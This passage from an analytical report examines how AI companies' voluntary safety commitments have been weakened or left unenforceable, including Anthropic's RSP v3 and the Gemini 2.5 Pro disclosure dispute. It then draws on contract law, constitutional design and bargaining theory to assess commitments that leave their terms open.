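Anthropic also retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a model that could automate the work of its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the rivals with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The company seems to expect a situation between these two, in which several developers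 are close together and at least one is careless. It promises no delay in that case, though it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also decides for itself which case applies, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic is still revising the threshold on which these promises depend. It changed its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Other changes since February have strengthened outside checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that oversees the company, can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. But in July Anthropic also narrowed the group of staff who must receive a completely unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

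#### Objections and defences

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees trust as the main issue because Anthropic had gone back on earlier commitments. Much of the argument is about how firm those commitments had been. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the changes, recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Williams and Freund point out that the exception for competitors had made every commitment conditional in principle, but they add that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

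Holden Karnofsky, who wrote that post, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky asks people to judge each change on its merits, and worries that companies will otherwise become afraid to admit mistakes. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," Karnofsky writes, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. This standard is sensible for a company's internal plans but works less well for a public promise, which is most useful to outsiders when the company would prefer to do something else. Stelling and colleagues similarly distinguish between using frameworks to help companies learn and using them to hold companies to account, and find that the current ones are better suited to learning.

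Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding; or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally as well.

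They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that it must seek outside review only in narrow circumstances. They say it could also have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a very capable model. Anthropic therefore had options between an unrealistic promise to pause and a list of non-binding goals.

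Anthropic was one of the Seoul pledge's most committed signatories, but its main argument also suggests that less than two years later, it did not think it could rely on the others. Twenty companies, including most of Anthropic's main rivals, had promised not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks. If Anthropic had expected them to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to fear stopping alone.

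### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded nine companies in six areas. The highest overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. These last four companies have no framework, though Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge.

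The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model came too close to a red line. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because companies no longer had to apply their rules strictly when competitors did not. Williams and Freund had feared in March that others would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. The index doesn't show that this happened. Google DeepMind, for one, had added its clause about competitors before version 3.0 came out.

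Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The grades are matters of judgement, since reviewers weighted the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute could not check what companies reported about themselves. But the finding about pauses rests on published texts, and Anthropic acknowledges its own change. The same panel gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework, so its members evidently thought a weakened policy with detailed definitions and some outside review was still better than the other companies' frameworks.

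### What the pledge achieved

The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to write frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the pledge. But Meta published one a week before the deadline, xAI produced at least a draft that month, and METR's entry suggests that Amazon, G42 and Microsoft had frameworks at about the same time. Some of these five might have written one anyway, but so many probably wouldn't have finished within a few months of each other without a deadline.

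The frameworks have also affected what companies do, at least at Anthropic. The company says its policy pushed it to develop classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is plausible. Karnofsky stresses how much work the ASL-3 safeguards took, and Anthropic might have put some of it off without a promise. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have also drawn on the frameworks when writing laws.

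Publication also lets readers compare companies. METR can put the thresholds for biological weapons side by side, showing that Microsoft distinguishes four levels of risk while Google DeepMind has one threshold. Readers can look up why graders disagree. Stelling and colleagues rank Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because they reward explicit written commitments, whereas the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind higher because it also considers companies' research and conduct.

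Comparing frameworks over time may be even more useful. Stelling and colleagues could show that Google DeepMind had deleted "2x" from a threshold only because the company had published the figure. Nobody can do the same for Mistral or Z.ai, because neither has published a limit that could be compared with a later, weaker one.

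## Can anyone show that an open-ended commitment has been broken?

It is easy to show that Mistral missed the deadline for a safety framework, but much harder to show that a company with a framework has broken one of its other Seoul commitments. Critics of Google faced this difficulty in 2025, when the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, three weeks before publishing a safety report. Google and its critics could each point to wording that supported them, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

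### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote the definition to study the European Union, but it works just as well for a company that has made a public promise.

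Under these conditions, the actor must feel obliged to give its account, so a company that explains itself only when it likes does not qualify. The actor must answer to a particular forum. Bovens therefore does not treat transparency as a form of accountability, because a company can publish a long report that nobody has the task of examining. Consequences must also be possible, even if the forum never imposes any.

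The definition is less strict in other ways. Consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish a government agency, but they can expose its failings to a parliament that can put pressure on it.

The Seoul commitments make each company an accountable actor, and paragraphs VII and VIII give it part of a duty to explain itself. But they create no forum, because neither the public nor a home government has a right to question a company and get an answer. They also provide no outside judge or penalty, so Google's critics had to create a forum themselves.

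### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google called the March release "experimental", but within days it offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The chronology below draws on TIME's report of August 2025 and *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the activist group PauseAI. It also draws on two Fortune articles, Nolan and Kahn (2025), *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google usually reports its safety tests in a document called a model card.

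| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model without a model card |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that the model has no report because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has not answered whether British or American government evaluators tested the model |
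| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release, with no mention of outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds detailed test results and mentions outside testers, but does not name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | Sixty UK parliamentarians publish an open letter, and TIME reports Google's fullest answer so far |

The parliamentarians came from several parties and included a former defence secretary, Des Browne. Their letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), accuses Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. Their number later grew to 63, including some from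 the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", some of them by the UK AI Security Institute. But it also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 only after the model's release on 25 March. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

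### The case, clause by clause

Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of this duty by reporting late and omitting outside testing from its first report. The charge has to be cautious because the paragraph concerns testing rather than publication. Google said it had tested the model before release, and outsiders could not check whether it had.

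It is also unclear how much testing the paragraph demands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made the company confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of its danger thresholds. Google then published results for Gemini 2.5 itself, which showed that the model reached none of those thresholds, although it did reach an early-warning level for cyberattacks. A company that relied only on the older tests on release day could still argue that it had assessed the new model's risks.

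The commitments do not define "deploying" either. Google planned to publish a model card at the full launch, as if the experimental release did not count as deployment. The parliamentarians answered that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". Their argument is stronger, because Google had given all its free users access to the model and, in a footnote to its own model card, treats the "experimental" model of March and the first "preview" model of April as the same one.

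Paragraph I adds that companies "should" consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". Critics can argue that early testing by the UK institute was plainly appropriate for such a capable model, especially as Google had given the institute earlier versions of Gemini. Google can argue that the judgement was its own, and the wording supports that. The paragraph also mentions home governments, but the commitments define these by the location of a company's headquarters, so Google's is the American government, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. Giving the UK institute the model late was a poor way to treat a safety tester, but it was not clearly a breach.

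The complaint about the late report has a different weakness. In a list of best practices before the numbered paragraphs, the companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations, and Paragraph VII requires public transparency about how they carry out their pledges, but neither passage sets a deadline. Most people would expect a safety report to appear with the model, when users and governments most need it, but a company that publishes 22 or 200 days later has still published. Google set its own schedule, under which it publishes a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after general release.

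The commitments are just as vague about what to disclose. In January 2025, Belfield was still trying to work out, in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, what companies should share before training starts and which information should go only to trusted actors such as governments.

The critics' strongest case rests on Paragraph VIII, which PauseAI argues Google "explicitly" violated. The paragraph requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess a model, so a company can't stay silent about them. For more than a month, Google published nothing about outside testing of this model, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about government evaluators.

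The most natural reading is that Google was in breach of paragraph VIII until August, when it explained how governments were involved. Its one sentence about outside testers, on 28 April, did not name them and hardly explained that involvement. Google could reply that the sentence was enough, because paragraph VIII does not require a company to name testers, report on each model separately or answer journalists. Since the paragraph has no deadline, Google can also call the explanation late rather than missing.

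The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company can also argue that they don't apply to a particular model. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.

To prove a breach, a critic needs both a standard to judge by and evidence of what the company did. Most of the complaints against Google lacked at least one.

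| Complaint | Is there a clear standard? | Is the evidence public? |
|---|---|---|
| Google did not assess the model properly before release | Partly: it must make an assessment, but of no stated depth | No, apart from Google's own account |
| Google should have involved outside evaluators earlier | No: "as appropriate" | Partly: Google has said only that the UK institute got the model after release |
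| Google reported too late | No: there is no deadline | Yes |
| Google disclosed too little | No: it may withhold secrets if the harm to its business outweighs the public benefit | No, because outsiders cannot see what it withheld |
| Google did not explain the role of outsiders | Mostly: some explanation must exist | Yes |

A neutral judge could have decided the last complaint from published documents. To decide the first, the judge would have needed Google's records. More evidence would not have settled the other three, because the companies and governments in Seoul never agreed on what counts as appropriate, late or too little.

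### No ruling from either host

The British government was the obvious candidate to judge, because it had announced the commitments with South Korea and its own institute knew when it had received the model. Before the open letter appeared, MPs put three written questions to the technology secretary. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page on a website that republishes such exchanges, records one about whether the secretary would discuss compliance with Google. A second page on the site records another MP's direct request for an assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the third, about how the government would get all the signatories to honour their pledges.

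Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave almost the same answer each time. Clark said that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the institute was in continuing discussions with all major developers. In the two answers about Google, Clark also welcomed the company's latest safety framework. Clark did not say in any of the answers whether Google had complied, or when the institute had received the model. The public learned the timing from Google almost two months later.

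The UK government has published no ruling since, and none of the coverage of the dispute mentions one from South Korea. A ruling might have been awkward for the UK, because its institute depends on companies to provide their models voluntarily, though this is an inference. The government has been similarly guarded about other companies. A minister declined to give "a running commentary" when asked in January 2026 which developers had given the institute early access, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

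### Grading the White House commitments

Academics have tried to judge companies where governments would not. The most thorough attempt concerns eight earlier commitments that seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover testing, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address major social problems.

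Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. They found that the commitments provided no "decidable criteria" for telling whether a company had done enough, so they turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a test for each. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Only Google and Inflection passed that test, which required a company to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

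Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the decisions and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

The scores averaged 53.3%, ranging from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 76.7%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

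The study cannot show that the average company broke nearly half of its promises, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they had done. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it, which is understandable for security work. High scores can also mislead. The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

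A company could also object that it never agreed to the researchers' tests. Meta claimed to have met its commitment to share information by publishing details of its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for this, because they required companies to share something beyond what they tell the public. Both are sensible readings of "information sharing". Meta did get the point on protecting children, for working with two child-protection organisations, but a stricter grader could have withheld it because the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

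Anyone who grades an open-ended commitment has to write the missing terms first, as the Midas Project and Stelling and colleagues did when they graded companies on the Seoul pledge and their frameworks. The grades are still useful because they show how differently companies behave when measured by one standard. But the researchers set that standard, so a company that scores badly can reject it without contradicting anything it signed.

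### Is bad publicity enough?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that public criticism is a consequence. Bovens would agree, at least in principle. His examples include Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose reputation and career suffered from publicity about allegations of nepotism. In the Gemini case, journalists asked questions, parliamentarians passed judgement, and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* called supporters to a protest on 30 June. The Seoul commitments helped all of them by giving them a promise from Google to quote.

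Google's next major release does look different. It launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and The Stack quoted from the safety report that day. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described the release as a preview in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, but this time the label did not cause a delay. SiliconANGLE (2025) named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers in its article on the launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises what outsiders found about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They had tested "a similar earlier version" of the model, which suggests that they did so before the release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had given only Google's internal results on these risks.

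The UK institute may also have received Gemini 3 early. The MP whose question prompted the "running commentary" reply assumed it had, and the minister did not confirm or deny it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the institute. A minister later told the House of Lords that this would include "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, as Parallel Parliament records. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* is voluntary and not legally binding, so the institute still has no right to receive a model.

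These changes match much of what the parliamentarians had asked for, and the timing makes it plausible that the criticism contributed. The changes could also have resulted from Google's revision of its framework in September or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which had started to apply in August. Google has not attributed the changes to the letter.

The improvement was also incomplete. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro refers only to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell which organisation ran which test. Zvi Mowshowitz found it "disappointing how little we know about external testing" and did not understand why Google would not name the testers.

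Publicity is also an uneven punishment. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because the company was close at hand. When the letter came out, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. A company with a good reputation and critics nearby has more to lose from an open letter than one with neither, even if it has behaved better.

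Critics also have to win the same argument again with each release, because publicity does not change what a company has promised. On its safety framework web page, which lists versions up to April 2026, Google DeepMind still commits to involving outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

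## When does it make sense to agree first and specify later?

Businesses often sign contracts without settling the price, and most constitutions leave some important questions to later legislation. Many of these arrangements work well, so the signatories in Seoul weren't necessarily wrong to leave the details open. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have studied when an open term does harm, and their answer depends largely on what happens if the parties never agree on it.

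### What courts do with an open term

English judges often say that "you cannot agree to agree". If a buyer and a seller leave the price to a later agreement, each can refuse any price the other proposes, and a court that picked a price would be imposing a bargain they never made.

The classic example is *May & Butcher Ltd v The King (Note)* (1934), decided in 1929 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. After the First World War, a government board was selling surplus tents and tent equipment. A firm of contractors, May & Butcher, agreed to buy all the stock that became available over a fixed period, at prices that "shall be agreed upon from time to time". The board later turned down the firm's offers and declared the arrangement over. May & Butcher sued and lost, because the two sides had never agreed on prices, payment dates or delivery periods.

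May & Butcher asked the court to apply a reasonable price, as the law did when a contract did not mention one. Viscount Dunedin, one of the judges, replied that this contract did mention the price, since it said that the two sides would agree on it. The firm would have been better off if the contract had left the price out. The contract also sent disputes to arbitration, but the trial judge held that a failure to agree on a price was not that kind of dispute.

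Three years later, in *Hillas & Co., Ltd. v. Arcos, Ltd* (1932), the same court, the House of Lords, enforced a contract with plenty of gaps. Hillas, an English timber merchant, had an option to buy a large quantity of Russian softwood from Arcos in 1931, at 5% below the official price list. Arcos, the company through which the Soviet government traded in Britain, sold the whole season's timber to someone else, then argued that the option had never bound it because the two companies still had to agree on essential terms. The House of Lords disagreed and restored an award of £30,000. The contract tied the price to a published list, and both companies knew the timber trade well enough for a court to work out the rest.

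English courts have since become more willing to fill gaps in contracts. *Contract Formation* (Hill, 2025) follows the cases up to a dispute about orange pulp between two companies, KSY and Citrosuco. Their contract covered 1,200 tonnes a year, with a fixed price for 400 tonnes and an "open price" for the other 800, which the companies were to agree by the previous December. The Court of Appeal asked whether they had meant to be bound even if they could not agree on that price, or to remain free to disagree. It decided that they had meant to be bound, at a reasonable or market price. The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal (*KSY Juice Blends UK Limited (Respondent) v Citrosuco GmbH (Appellant)*, 2025).

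A judge then had to decide the price. Solicitors Journal's *KSY Juice Blends v Citrosuco* reports that the pulp had no ready market of its own, so the judge set its price at 70% of the price of frozen concentrated orange juice. Citrosuco had argued for 50%. KSY won about €1.1 million before interest.

The pulp case might have gone the other way if nobody could have identified a reasonable price. Hill quotes the Court of Appeal's reasoning that parties who know there is no objective standard must have intended to bargain freely. In an earlier case, a contract let one side keep providing services for as long as the two sides should "reasonably" agree. The court refused to choose a period, because people with different commercial interests would disagree about what period was reasonable.

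#### Default terms in American law

The reasonable price in the pulp case is a default term, or fallback rule. An American statute, the Uniform Commercial Code section in the New York State Senate's *Open Price Term*, provides one too. It lets a buyer and a seller make a binding contract without a price if they intend to. If they later fail to agree on one, the price is whatever is reasonable at the time of delivery. The official commentary, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, expressly rejects the formula that "an agreement to agree is unenforceable".

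The code also deals with people who abuse an open term. A seller with the right to set the price must set it in good faith, which for a merchant includes following the reasonable standards of the trade. If the contract leaves the price to an outside standard or procedure and one side stops it from working, the other side may cancel the contract or set a reasonable price itself.

The parties may also name an expert to settle the term. If that expert is unavailable, the Hawaii State Legislature's text treats grading cotton differently from valuing a painting. Another expert can grade the cotton, so the contract probably survives. But if the parties chose a particular expert to value a painting that has no market price, they may have trusted only that person's judgement, and there may be no contract without it.

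#### A promise to keep talking

In *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992), the House of Lords considered a weaker promise, which was only to negotiate. Mr and Mrs Miles agreed in principle to sell their photographic business and its premises to the Walford brothers for £2 million. They also agreed to break off talks with other buyers if the Walfords produced a letter from their bank. The Walfords produced the letter, but the Mileses sold to somebody else. The Walfords thought the property was worth £3 million and claimed the difference, but recovered only £700 in wasted expenses.

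Lord Ackner held that "a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal content". Negotiators are entitled to pursue their own interests and walk out, and a court cannot tell whether someone walked out for a good enough reason. An American appeals court had been more willing to enforce such agreements in 1986, but the House of Lords declined to follow it.

However, Lord Ackner thought that the Mileses could have made a binding promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period. A court can check whether a seller talked to a rival buyer before a given date far more easily than it can check the seller's sincerity. People who cannot promise to reach an agreement can still promise not to do something specific while they negotiate. In Seoul, neither the ministers nor the companies promised to hold anything back until thresholds were set.

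The Seoul texts are not contracts, so no court would apply these rules to them. But the ministers' plan for thresholds has much the same defect as the tent contract, because it depends entirely on a further agreement. Adding the word "reasonable" would not have helped much, because intolerable risk has no market price or agreed benchmark. A useful default would have to set a specific provisional limit or name a body with the power to set one.

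### Leaving a term vague on purpose

Parties sometimes choose a vague term when they could write a precise one. The usual explanation is that it takes time to foresee every contingency and agree on wording for it. Most contingencies never happen, so it can be cheaper to write something vague and let a court interpret it if necessary. Scott and Triantis (2005) use this trade-off between drafting and enforcement in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* to justify the frequent use of vague terms in business contracts.

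*Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) examines why vague terms survive even in deals worth billions, where a precise alternative would be easy to write. When one company agrees to buy another, the contract usually lets the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the target's business. After the September 2001 attacks and again in the financial crisis, lawyers predicted that companies would replace this phrase with a numerical threshold, such as a set fall in earnings, but few did. The vagueness can be expensive. When the chemical company Hexion tried to get out of buying its rival Huntsman, the two sides disagreed about which measure of earnings to use and whether to compare quarters or years.

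Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of litigating a vague test can be useful. A precise test is cheap to enforce but often gives the wrong answer. A company's profits may fall by 30% in a bad quarter although its prospects are fine, or hold up while its main product is about to become obsolete. With a vague test, a seller who wants to make the buyer complete the purchase has to pay for a lawsuit, and a seller who knows the business is in trouble is less likely to do so because they expect to lose.

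Suppose, using invented figures, that winning a lawsuit is worth 100 to the seller, suing costs 40, and the court gets the answer right 70% of the time. A seller with a sound business expects to gain 70 − 40 = 30 by suing, so it sues. A seller whose business has collapsed would win only if the court made a mistake, so it expects 30 − 40 = −10 and does not sue. The court is fairly unreliable, but the cost of using it deters sellers with bad cases. In this example, that works only if a lawsuit costs between 30 and 70, because both kinds of seller would sue if it cost less and neither would if it cost more.

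The theory depends on a court that is right more often than not and whose decisions people must obey. The AI summits have no such court. An AI company that chooses vague wording makes drafting easier without risking an expensive lawsuit in which the truth might come out, unless some other law provides for one.

Choi and Triantis also discuss less flattering reasons for vagueness. Bankers and consultants may get their fees only if the parties sign, so they have little reason to raise a problem that will surface later. Each side may assume the wording means what it hopes. And a negotiator who asks for precision may seem to be expecting a fight. Choi and Triantis doubt that careless advisers explain the vagueness in the largest deals, because companies watch those advisers closely and the advisers have reputations to protect. Carelessness seems a more plausible explanation for summits, whose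 organisers need a text by the closing day and may have moved to other jobs by the time it fails.

*Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas, 2023) turns such considerations into a series of questions for people drafting contracts. Thomas favours vague wording if precision would reveal confidential information, or would contain errors that let the other side get around the rule. In the second case, Thomas suggests adding precise examples to the vague term if the remaining considerations favour precision, much as the Seoul commitments asked companies to give examples of situations they would find intolerable. But Thomas favours precision, even when it is expensive, for provisions central to what the parties mean to do, and a threshold is surely central to a promise not to exceed one.

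### Agreements that the parties enforce themselves

Some vague agreements work without a court. Robert Scott, a contract scholar at Columbia Law School, argued in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Indefinite Agreements* (2003) that businesses often leave terms indefinite because they expect to enforce them informally. An employer may promise a good worker a fair bonus without defining "fair". If the bonus is insulting, the worker can leave, put in less effort, or warn others. Both may know whether the bonus was fair, even if neither could prove it to a judge. Scott also drew on experiments in which many people rewarded fair treatment and punished unfair treatment even when this left them worse off.

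Studies of individual contracts provide some evidence that coercive penalties crowd out voluntary cooperation. Scott and Stephan extend this idea to states in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*. If countries respond the same way, a treaty with a powerful court could sometimes produce less cooperation than one without. This is a serious argument for soft agreements, and it means adding penalties to a pledge will not always improve it.

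But the employer and the worker can see what each other does, and they meet again every day. AI companies know much less about one another's unreleased models, tests and security, and the public knows even less. If a company can't tell whether its rivals are keeping their promises, it can't reward those that do. A rival might also gain so much from breaking one promise that later retaliation wouldn't matter. Self-enforcement would work best for the parts of a pledge that outsiders can observe, such as whether a company has published its safety framework, and worst for the risks of models a company uses only internally.

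### Leaving decisions to a later legislature

Constitutions are perhaps the most encouraging example of deferral. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, examined 981 national constitutions for clauses that leave a matter for the legislature to settle "by law". They checked 120 topics and found that 59% of the constitutions left at least one to later legislation. Those constitutions left 3.9 topics on average, and El Salvador's 1944 constitution left 18. The practice was more common after the Second World War than before it.

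In Ginsburg and Dixon's account, putting off a decision can reduce two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and trouble of reaching agreement, which rise when the parties distrust each other, hide information or hold out for a better offer. Error costs come from choosing a rule that turns out badly. During the drafting of Kenya's constitution, opponents and supporters of abortion rights agreed that there should be rules on abortion but disagreed about what they should be. In South Africa, the drafters of the 1996 constitution worried that land reform might damage the food supply, so they left most of the details to the legislature, which could change its policy as evidence came in.

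Insisting on a finished text can also do damage. The United States pressed Iraq to complete its constitution by a fixed date, although the main factions had not agreed and Sunni parties had boycotted the previous election. Ginsburg and Dixon write that the rush arguably hastened Iraq's slide into civil war.

They also found that constitutions with more of these clauses tended to last longer. Each extra clause was associated with a roughly 5% lower risk that the constitution would end, after they allowed for factors such as democracy, ethnic divisions and the lifespan of earlier constitutions. Deferral may not be the cause, because people who trust their future legislators are more likely to leave decisions to them, and a country with that much trust may have a longer-lived constitution anyway.

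Constitution-makers can leave unsettled questions to a legislature, which meets regularly, has staff and can usually decide by a simple majority. The groups that could not agree on the constitution don't all have to agree on the later law. The ministers in Seoul lacked this advantage, because each decision at an AI summit needs the same governments' consent as the last one. Putting a question off makes a decision more likely when the later body can outvote the objectors, but may not when their consent is still needed.

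Ginsburg and Dixon warn that even a legislature may leave a gap in the constitution unfilled because lawmakers have other priorities. They also consider whether constitution-makers might care more about being seen to succeed than about succeeding, and so leave the hard questions to others. They think this is untrue of most constitution-makers, who usually want their work to last. The suspicion is more reasonable for officials who organise a single two-day summit.

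### Binding, exact and in whose hands

International lawyers and political scientists often describe agreements using three terms from *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues. Obligation is how far the agreement legally binds its members. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give a third party to interpret the rules, settle disputes or write further rules. Each can be high or low regardless of the other two.

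Governments that leave an agreement's terms open can make up for the lack of precision with delegation. If they can't agree on a limit, they may be able to agree on who will set it. Delegating means giving up control, which governments resist most in matters of national security. The Seoul Ministerial Statement was low on obligation, precision and delegation. In a companion article, Abbott and Duncan Snidal defended such soft agreements as quicker to reach and as a way for governments to learn before they bind themselves. That defence is strongest when the governments have arranged to use what they learn.

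James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains why conditions that make an agreement easier to enforce can also make it harder to reach. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over the terms, each holding out in the hope that the other will give in. Once they agree, each is tempted to cheat. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating is less attractive, because the victim has many chances to retaliate. But the terms will also apply for a long time, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

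This suggests that governments should find it easier to accept a limit that expires in two years than a permanent one, because less depends on it. They would still have to deal with one another after it expired, so they would keep some reason not to cheat. But they would have to bargain again every two years, and a government that disliked the limit could wait for it to lapse. It could not do that with a provisional limit that stays in force until the parties replace it.

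### A worked illustration

Some invented figures for the factory owner and the town council who want to limit dust emissions show how these considerations fit together. Each figure is the combined value to both sides. The right limit is worth 10, and a wrong one is worth 16 less, or −6. If they fix a limit today, they have an even chance of getting it wrong, so it is worth 10 − (0.5 × 16) = 2 on average.

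The two sides could instead wait a year for better evidence. Extra pollution during that year does 1 unit of harm, and the later talks succeed with probability p. If the talks succeed, the two sides find the right limit, which is worth 10. If they fail, the town never has a limit, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 10p − 1, which exceeds 2 only if p is greater than 0.3.

They could also adopt today's best guess as a provisional limit that stands unless they agree on a better one. With probability p they end up with the right limit, worth 10, and otherwise they keep the provisional one, worth 2. The expected value is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 4.4 when p is 0.3.

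| Chance that later talks succeed | Fix the limit today | Wait, with no limit meanwhile | Adopt a provisional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 8 | 9.2 |

The provisional limit is the best option in every row, but the assumptions favor it. The calculation ignores any harm the limit does in the first year and any cost of revising it. It also assumes that talks are equally likely to succeed with or without a provisional limit. In practice, whichever side likes the provisional limit may refuse to change it. If talks would succeed 80% of the time without a provisional limit, waiting would be worth 7, and the provisional limit would be better only if talks to revise it succeeded more than 62.5% of the time.

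Today's guess must also be better, on average, than no limit. If a wrong limit did 24 units of harm instead of 16, setting one today would be worth −2 on average. A provisional limit would then beat waiting only if the talks were more likely than not to succeed, since otherwise the two sides would probably be stuck with a bad rule. The case for waiting is strongest when a mistaken limit would do great damage and be hard to undo.

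The 30% figure, on the other hand, is too low, because it assumes a later limit is always right. If a later limit had only an 80% chance of being right, it would be worth 6.8, and the talks would need more than a 44% chance of success to justify waiting.

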